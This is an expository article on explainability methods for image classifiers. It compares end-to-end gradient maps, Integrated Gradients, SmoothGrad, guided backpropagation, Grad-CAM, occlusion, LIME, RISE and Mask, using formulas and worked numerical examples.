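# Mask, Grad-CAM and feature visualization compared with end-to-end gradient explanations of image classifiers

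## Image classifiers and the four questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "husky", "goldfish" or "street sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, are learned from labelled pictures. The widely used ResNet-50 has about 25 million of them, a figure *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses to show why people call such models black boxes. We can inspect every multiplication in the network and still not know why it classified a particular photograph as "husky".

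Researchers have built several families of methods that show part of the answer as a picture. Most produce an attribution map, often called a saliency map, which is an array of scores for how important each pixel or region is to one output on one image. Feature visualization produces a new image instead. The families use different calculations, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside a classifier.

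### From pixels to class scores

A classifier is a function, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as S: ℝᵈ → ℝᶜ, where d is the number of input values and C the number of classes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. C is usually 1,000 for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which many of these networks train.

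The raw score S_c that the network gives to class c is the logit. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A class's probability can change while its logit stays the same. Suppose three classes have logits 5, 4 and 0. The first class then has a probability of about 0.73. If the second logit drops from 4 to 1, the first class's probability rises to about 0.98. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits because a procedure that raises a class's probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better pictures from logits, but adds that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through. The choice matters when comparing Grad-CAM, which uses the logit, with Mask, which uses the probability in its standard settings.

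Convolutional layers do most of the computation between pixels and logits. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative results with zero, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). The grid of activations that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps, one per channel. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest activation in each small block. Each later activation therefore depends on a wider patch of the image, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 the last feature maps measure only 7 × 7.

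The network must then turn these maps into one number per class. Many networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map Aᵏ with its mean, (1/Z) Σ_ij Aᵏ_ij, where Z is the number of cells. A final linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the means. Older networks such as VGG use fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every activation from the previous layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out that convolutional layers keep spatial information that fully connected layers lose, which makes the last convolutional layer a promising place to look for the image regions behind a decision.

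Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens using weights that depend on the tokens, so distant patches can interact directly.

### Backpropagation, and where to cut the network

A derivative measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. A network is a series of nested functions, so the chain rule gives its derivative as a product of the derivatives of its layers. Backpropagation computes this product efficiently, starting from the chosen score and working back one layer at a time. Simonyan and colleagues write out the rules: at a convolution, the backward signal passes through the same filter, flipped; at a ReLU, it continues where the input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere; at max pooling, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. A single backward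 pass gives the derivative with respect to all 150,528 input values. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, while explanation methods hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to something else, such as the input values.

The gradient is exact for very small changes to the pixels but can be a poor guide to large ones, as a network with two pixels shows. Let the hidden unit be h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and the score S = 3h. At the image (1, 1), the ReLU is active, and the derivatives are 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the second. At the image (0, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so its output and both derivatives are zero. Yet raising the first pixel from 0 to 1 would raise the score from 0 to 3.

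Differentiating softmax by the same rule shows what separates a map of the probability from a map of the logit:

∂P_c/∂x = P_c (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

The gradient of one class's probability thus contains the gradients of all the other classes as well.

Backpropagation need not run all the way to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, make this explicit by dividing the network into an early and a later part:

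f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

They treat f_pre as preprocessing and ask the attribution method to explain only f_explain. For an end-to-end gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to the input pixels through every layer, f_pre is the identity (it does nothing) and f_explain is the whole network. For Grad-CAM in its usual form, f_pre contains all the convolutional layers, and only the classification head at the end remains to explain. With h = f_pre(x), the chain rule reads

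∂f/∂x = (∂h/∂x)ᵀ ∂f_explain/∂h

The end-to-end gradient is the full product, while Grad-CAM computes only the factor on the right. Grad-CAM then uses each cell's position in the feature map to locate it in the image. On a 224 × 224-pixel image, each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers a 32 × 32-pixel square, although the cell's receptive field may extend well beyond that square.

Rao and colleagues argue that explaining the head alone is much easier than explaining the whole network, and that maps from deep layers should localize better because the activations there already mark detected high-level features. Their longer version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), describes a possible trade-off between how much of the network a map explains and how well it localizes. Grad-CAM maps may therefore look tidier than speckled gradient maps partly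 because they explain less of the network.

### Four questions

Each family starts from a different question about the network, and the questions cover different stretches of it.

| Question | Family | Stretch of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the class score respond to a tiny change in each pixel? | End-to-end gradients | Pixels to score | Attribution map for one image |
| What happens to the score when a region is removed? | Mask and other perturbation methods | Pixels to score | Attribution map for one image |
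| Where are the internal features that count towards the class active? | Grad-CAM and its relatives | Chosen layer to score | Coarse attribution map for one image |
| What input would a unit respond to most? | Feature visualization | Pixels to unit | Synthetic image |

The first two questions can have different answers even for a linear classifier, S = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel. Its gradient is w for every image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that a map that is the same for every image cannot show what matters in a particular one. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the score falls by w_i x_i, which depends on the image. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 5 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.8. Both maps are correct, but the gradient ranks the first pixel far above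 the second, while removal gives the first pixel no importance.

The fourth question also has an exact answer for a linear classifier. Simonyan and colleagues look for the image that maximizes the class score minus a penalty, λ‖x‖², on the size of the pixel values. In the linear case that image is w/(2λ), which is again the weights, multiplied by a constant. The first and fourth questions therefore lead to the same picture up to scale, but they lead to different pictures once the network is nonlinear.

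Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what it means to vary the input. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in any direction, including changes no camera would produce. Removal measures the effect of large changes of one kind. Because the network cannot process an image with missing pixels, removal needs a baseline to replace the missing information. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur, and a removal map always depends on which baseline is chosen.

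Feature visualization differs more fundamentally from the other three families because it explains a unit (a single activation, a whole channel or a class logit) rather than one prediction on one image. Simonyan and colleagues introduced both kinds of method in the same paper and noted that their synthesized class images don't correspond to any particular input image. Selvaraju and colleagues distinguished such images from their own maps for the same reason. A heatmap over a dog's head doesn't show whether the fur or the eyes raised the score. A synthetic image full of fur can suggest what a unit responds to, but not whether that unit affected the score for a particular photograph. Ranking a synthesized image against an attribution map makes sense only for a task in which either could help.

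Attribution maps made with the same method can also answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what these maps are for, and distinguish the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture may be the right thing to highlight when the alternative is another breed, but irrelevant when it is a cat.

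The usual family names obscure much of this. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, class Grad-CAM as gradient-based and Mask as perturbation-based. Fel classes Mask as gradient-based and Grad-CAM as "internal", while Rao and colleagues call Grad-CAM activation-based. Abhishek and Kamath also say that perturbation methods need only forward passes through the network. That is true of sliding a grey square over the picture, but Mask also needs backward passes because it finds its region by gradient descent, using 300 steps in the standard settings.

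All four families compute gradients. In Simonyan and colleagues' map, the explanation is the gradient itself, computed once at the original image. Grad-CAM averages a gradient over each feature map and uses the averages as weights. Mask uses gradients to search for a region to delete, and feature visualization uses them to search for an image to synthesize. A slower search without derivatives could in principle find the same mask or image, so a fact about the gradient at a photograph does not necessarily apply to a mask or a synthesized image.

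### Why the maps are hard to compare

Explanations are hard to compare because, as Rao and colleagues state, no ground-truth attributions exist for a given network and photograph. A box drawn around the object is an unreliable substitute because it shows only where the object is, and networks also use context. Fel gives the example of a classifier that recognizes cats by the grass around them. A good explanation of that classifier would highlight the grass, so it would score poorly on a test based on the outline of the cat.

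The underlying distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined these terms for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but the definitions also apply to images. They argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

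Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector on ordinary photographs. An edge detector outlines sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, yet its output looked much like the maps of some established attribution methods. Such an outline looks sensible because it usually follows the object, but it contains no information about any classifier.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without reflecting the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although those words had nothing to do with the model's reasons. The example is artificial, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

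Only indirect evidence of an explanation's faithfulness is available. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Researchers usually check this by altering the regions that a map ranks highest and measuring how the score changes. The same study warns that the results depend on the size of the altered patches, on what replaces them, and on whether the score belongs to the predicted class or the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for a network that needs only one visible eye to recognize a dog, because covering either eye alone has no effect even though covering both has a large one. Language models present the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of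 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different indirect measures can lead to different conclusions.

Fong and Vedaldi propose treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs, and measuring its faithfulness by how accurate those predictions are. This suits Mask well, because a tester can delete the region and see whether the score falls. It also suits gradients for very small changes. It fits Grad-CAM less easily, because a Grad-CAM map does not by itself imply any particular change in the score, so the tester has to supply one.

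Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every such test. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. By that standard, Grad-CAM could be faithful enough for one combination of network and kind of photograph but not for another.

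## Gradients taken from the class score back to the pixels

The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the network around an image x₀ with a first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

The network then behaves like a linear classifier with weights w, but only close to x₀. This is an instance of local function approximation, which explains a model near one input by fitting a simple function to it there. Each pixel (i, j) has three derivatives, one per colour k, and the map keeps the largest magnitude:

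M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Two maps of the same gradient can look quite different, depending on how they treat its sign and its largest values. Taking the magnitude discards the sign, which gives the direction of the change. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this gives clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on the scene. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. It suggests keeping the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white. The paper also caps the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients so large that the rest of the map can come out almost black.

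### Multiplying by the input

Fong and Vedaldi, who objected that a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, start from deletion instead. Multiply each pixel by a number m_i, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it, and differentiate the score with respect to m_i at m_i = 1:

∂S_c(m ⊙ x)/∂m_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Gradient times input is the rate at which the score would start to fall as the pixel fades towards zero. For a linear classifier it equals w_i x_i, the same value that removing the pixel gives, and unlike the gradient w_i it depends on the image. The sum of these values over all pixels, plus the bias, is the score.

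Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values always gives zero importance to a pixel with value zero. If black is encoded as zero, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball. The affected colour depends on the encoding. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the mean subtracted, so for that network zero stands for an average colour. Multiplication also copies structure from the photograph into the map. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there, so a crisp outline may provide little information about the classifier.

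### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Multiplying by the input does not help where the network's response has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If the output of a function with one input, x, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Gradient times input is also 0 there, even though only the input could have raised the output. An image classifier can saturate in the same way when an image contains more than enough evidence for a class.

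Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, which in the image experiments is the probability of the top class. In the example, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, each pixel's attribution is its share of the difference in output between the baseline and the image.

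Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, because they found no empirical test that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from damage done by the test itself. Three of the axioms carry most of the argument:

- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires zero for any feature that the function ignores.
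- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged.
- **Completeness:** the attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the saturation example shows, but satisfies implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function. Integrated Gradients is also implementation invariant. Its completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in the class score.

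A pair of small networks from the same paper shows what implementation invariance demands:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for each function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the score back through the layers using their own rules, give f and g different attributions.

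The axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one to choose from. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map has one value for each input feature, while the prediction fixes only their sum, so infinitely many maps can have the right sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem from the economics of cost sharing to argue for methods that integrate gradients along a path, and show that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. But averaging over many paths can satisfy the same axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to x₁, while the Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the features on, attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference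 between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

The path matters even in very simple functions. For F = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 1/2. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because the output changes only during the second step. Both attributions are complete because they sum to 1, the total change in F.

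The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the saturation example is 1 instead of 0, the attribution at x = 2 falls from 1 to 0, because the output is the same at both ends. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal, which for images usually means black, though they accept that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, black pixels again get zero attribution, since x_i − x′_i is zero. Integrated gradients does improve on gradient times input in one way, because shifting or rescaling the pixel values leaves the attributions unchanged if the baseline and the model change with them. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance.

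In practice, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large. Later variants change the path or the baseline. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image, Guided Integrated Gradients steers the path through regions of low gradient, and Expected Gradients averages over baselines drawn from the data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline and path along with the heatmap.

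### Why the maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues tested one possible cause by tracking the derivative for a single pixel while they added a tiny amount of noise to the image. The image looked the same throughout and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivative changed sharply. A map computed from a single image therefore shows arbitrary values of derivatives that fluctuate under tiny changes to the image.

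Depth contributes to the noise in these gradients. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks with random weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs shrinks with the number of layers L as 1/2^L. As layers are added, the gradients change from resembling brown noise, which drifts gradually, to resembling white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

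Differentiation amplifies small, rapid variations in the class score. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10 in either direction. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives the general form of this result. If we break the classifier's function into waves, taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so small, rapid waves can dominate the map. Frequency here means how fast the score varies as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

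*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces the fine detail across the picture to a separate cause, the layers that shrink feature maps. Max pooling passes the backward signal to only one position in each block, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, whereas average pooling spreads the signal evenly. In a ResNet-50, the share of high spatial frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer, whether or not the network had been trained, and replacing max pooling with average pooling removed much of the effect. Striding, which moves a filter more than one pixel at a time, also contributes.

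The proposed remedy, FORGrad, filters high spatial frequencies out of the gradient and raises the faithfulness scores of all the gradient methods tested. The cut-off frequency is chosen on training images to maximize the same kind of score, so some of the improvement comes from tuning for that score. A second finding, less dependent on this tuning, is that a filtered gradient predicted the change in the class score almost as well as the full gradient for the small perturbations tested.

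The speckle is not necessarily an error. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) examines whether it is noise or a consequence of the network's structure, and links fine detail in the gradient to the sharpness of the function that a ReLU network computes. Smilkov and colleagues mention that adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, exploit the few pixels with very large gradients. The network is sensitive to those pixels, but they may be a poor guide to why it recognized a gazelle.

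### What smoothing changes

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S_c/∂x at x + ε_k, where ε_k ~ N(0, σ²)

Each number in a SmoothGrad map is the average slope of the class score in a small neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise whose σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They inspected 200 images by eye and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but did not measure faithfulness.

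Because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, SmoothGrad with enough samples gives the gradient of a smoother classifier, which averages the original classifier's scores over noisy copies of each picture. The map is correct for that smoother classifier but only approximate for the one in use. Blurring a finished map, as some tests do with Integrated Gradients, has no such interpretation.

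SmoothGrad overcomes saturation only if the noise moves some inputs onto the sloping part of the function. In the one-variable example at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.2 almost never brings the input below 1, so the average slope stays at practically 0. With σ = 1, the average slope rises to about 0.16.

Several variants use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. VarGrad takes their variance, and SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of their squares. The table compares them for pixel A, whose gradient is 4 in every copy, and pixel B, whose gradient is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the rest.

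| Combination | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (signed mean) | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 16 | 9 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 9 |

SmoothGrad and VarGrad rank the two pixels in opposite orders. VarGrad highlights pixels whose influence changes as the image changes, so it is zero everywhere for a linear classifier. The variants that discard the gradient's sign also cannot be interpreted as the gradient of a smoothed classifier.

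The noise level is a further choice. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that noise suppresses rapid variation while the gradient amplifies it, so together they let through a band of frequencies. For SmoothGrad-Squared the weight on frequency ω is

‖ω‖² exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²)

Doubling σ halves the frequency at which this weight peaks. Maps made at different noise levels therefore describe different parts of the network's behaviour, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such maps can contradict each other about a pixel. They propose either choosing σ by a rule or combining maps from several noise levels. Choosing the σ whose map looks most sensible would favour whatever the user already believed.

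Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with signs. The average gradient can change sign depending on how much of the path the average covers, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the pixel counted against the class.

### Methods that alter the backward pass

The methods so far use true derivatives. Another group changes the rules of backpropagation, so the result is no longer the network's gradient. DeconvNet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), originally showed which input patterns excite individual feature maps. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative, DeconvNet blocks it where the signal itself is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks it in both cases.

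| ReLU's input | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking negative signals can hide real effects. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the backward signal reaching the ReLU is always −1, because the ReLU's output is subtracted. Both altered methods therefore return 0 for every x, including x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1.

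Guided backpropagation produces some of the sharpest pictures of any method. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analyse a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights and prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for any class, while the plain gradient is random noise.

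At each patch of the image, the ReLU lets through only filters that point in roughly the same direction as the patch. Blocking negative signals leaves only positive weights on those filters, so their weighted sum points along the patch while their other components cancel. This is easier with small filters. About a thousand 3 × 3 filters on a colour image are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each unit covers the whole image, even 70,000 hidden units reconstructed a small image less well than 64 convolutional filters did. DeconvNet needs max pooling to produce the same effect, because the pooling layer tends to select positions where the filter matched.

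Training changes the result from full to partial reconstruction. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so patches without these patterns drop out and the background disappears, which makes the picture look even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In a trained VGG-16, plain gradient maps differed far more between classes than guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps did. When they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", the gradient map changed considerably and the other two hardly changed.

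The theorem covers random weights. The argument for trained networks is less rigorous and relies on a pattern in the weights of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The plain gradient also differed strongly between classes in an untrained VGG-16, so a map that changes with the class is not necessarily informative. However, if a map barely changes between classes, it cannot explain why the network chose one over another.

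LRP alters the backward pass differently, dividing the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. According to Wang and colleagues, its basic version, ε-LRP, equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor if one ignores a small term added for numerical stability. Sarpong and Commey limit this equivalence to ReLU networks without bias terms.

### Vision transformers

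Gradient maps of vision transformers have an additional problem: the division into patches often leaves a visible grid. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, address this by splitting the gradient into two parts. They write each layer as an input-dependent matrix acting on its input, F(X) = L(X)X + B. In an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. With a single number as input, F(x) = a(x)x + b, the product rule gives

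F′(x) = a(x) + a′(x)x

The first term is the operation the layer applies to this input, and the second is how that operation changes with the input. If a(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), the first term stays within 1% of 1, while near x = 1 the second varies between about −10 and 10. DAVE drops the second term. It then averages the first over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, undoing each rotation so that the maps line up, and multiplies the result by the input.

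On DeiT-III, a vision transformer, 82.4% of DAVE's attribution fell inside the box around the object, compared with 67.3% for gradient times input and 68.1% for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On the older ViT-B/16, a version of LRP adapted to transformers scored slightly higher than DAVE, with 80.8% against 78.6%. These figures measure localization, not faithfulness.

DAVE also alters the backward pass, because it holds the attention weights fixed while differentiating. This discards the part of the gradient that captures how a pixel affects the output by redirecting attention to another part of the image. Averaging over nearby images recovers some of this effect. Which part of the gradient is discarded depends on how the layers are written, so two networks that compute the same function may get different maps.

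Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the exact gradients and change how a path method uses them. Their method, ERIG, divides the change in output at each step of the path among the pixels, with shares

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the pixel's gradient at that step and τ is a temperature. A high τ makes the shares nearly equal and a low τ concentrates them on the pixels with the largest gradients. Across eleven convolutional and transformer networks, ERIG's maps were on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method. On tests that depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, its average lead was 0.44%.

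The formula suggests one reason for the gap. A large enough τ would give every pixel the same share, making the map extremely stable but useless for showing which pixels matter. The shares add up to one, so ERIG satisfies completeness. But because every share is positive, even a pixel that the network ignores receives some credit, which violates the dummy axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies.

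## Mask and other methods that remove parts of the image

Gradient methods estimate a pixel's importance from slopes. A more direct approach is to remove part of the image and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, sliding it across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. Their method, occlusion, gives a patch p the score

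φ_p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by the filling)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely class. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the class. A feature can therefore be very active but have little effect on the class score.

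The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those regions contained evidence for a competing class. Occlusion is also slow. Moving a 64-pixel square across a 224-pixel image 8 pixels at a time takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the classifier. More fundamentally, as Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion measures what a patch contributes only when the rest of the image is present. It can therefore miss duplicated evidence, such as a dog's two eyes.

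LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind, removes several regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. It then fits a linear function g(z) = w·z to the classifier's outputs, where z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimizes

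Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The weights w are the explanation. Like the gradient, this is a local function approximation, but it covers much larger changes to the image. The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, out of 2⁵⁰ possible subsets. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin note that hiding superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", and that a linear function may fit badly even close to the image. The map also depends on how the algorithm divides the picture, a problem that *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines for images of documents.

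RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, does without superpixels. It generates random 7 × 7 grids in which each cell has an even chance of staying visible, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, shifts them at random and multiplies the image by each one. A pixel's score is the average class probability over all the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

S_i ≈ (1 / (N·E[M])) Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) M_k,i

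Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's score is the mean prediction when that pixel is visible, ignoring the intermediate values created by enlarging the masks. A pixel that the classifier ignores therefore gets the average prediction instead of zero, so only differences within the map are informative. Random sampling also leaves noise in the background, especially when objects vary in size.

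### The deletion and preservation games

Mask replaces random sampling with a directed search. The mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Fong and Vedaldi define three ways to apply a mask to an image x₀, which they write as Φ(x₀; m):

- **Constant:** m(u)x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))μ₀, where μ₀ is an average colour
- **Noise:** m(u)x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))η(u), where η(u) is Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel
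- **Blur:** a Gaussian blur at u with standard deviation σ₀(1 − m(u)), where σ₀ = 10 pixels

The published blur formula uses σ₀m(u), which would blur the pixels that the mask is supposed to keep, so the version above follows the convention of the other two formulas.

In the deletion game, the search looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score f_c fall:

min_m λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

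The first term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes, and λ sets the price of each deleted pixel. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone:

min_m λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Deletion has to remove enough evidence to stop the classifier recognizing the object, while preservation only has to keep enough for the classifier to recognize it. The region removed and the region kept can therefore be very different when an image contains the same evidence twice.

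### An example with two pixels

Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0. Either pixel alone gives the full score.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each pixel |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 for each pixel |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 for each pixel |
| Deletion game, λ below 1/2 | Deletes both pixels |
| Preservation game, λ between 0 and 1 | Any mask with m₁ + m₂ = 1 |

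The gradient is zero because the function is flat at (1, 1), and occluding either pixel changes nothing because the remaining pixel still gives a score of 1. Integrated Gradients divides the score equally between the two pixels because the gradient is nonzero on the first half of its path, as in the saturation example. RISE gives each pixel a score of 1 if masks keep pixels independently with probability 1/2. A third pixel with no effect on the function would score 3/4.

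In the deletion game, the objective is 1 if nothing is deleted, 1 + λ if one pixel is deleted and 2λ if both are deleted, because the score then drops from 1 to 0. Deleting both minimizes the objective when λ is below 1/2. The preservation game has no unique solution, because the masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) all give an objective of λ − 1. A map that keeps only the first pixel is a correct solution, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the second pixel is irrelevant.

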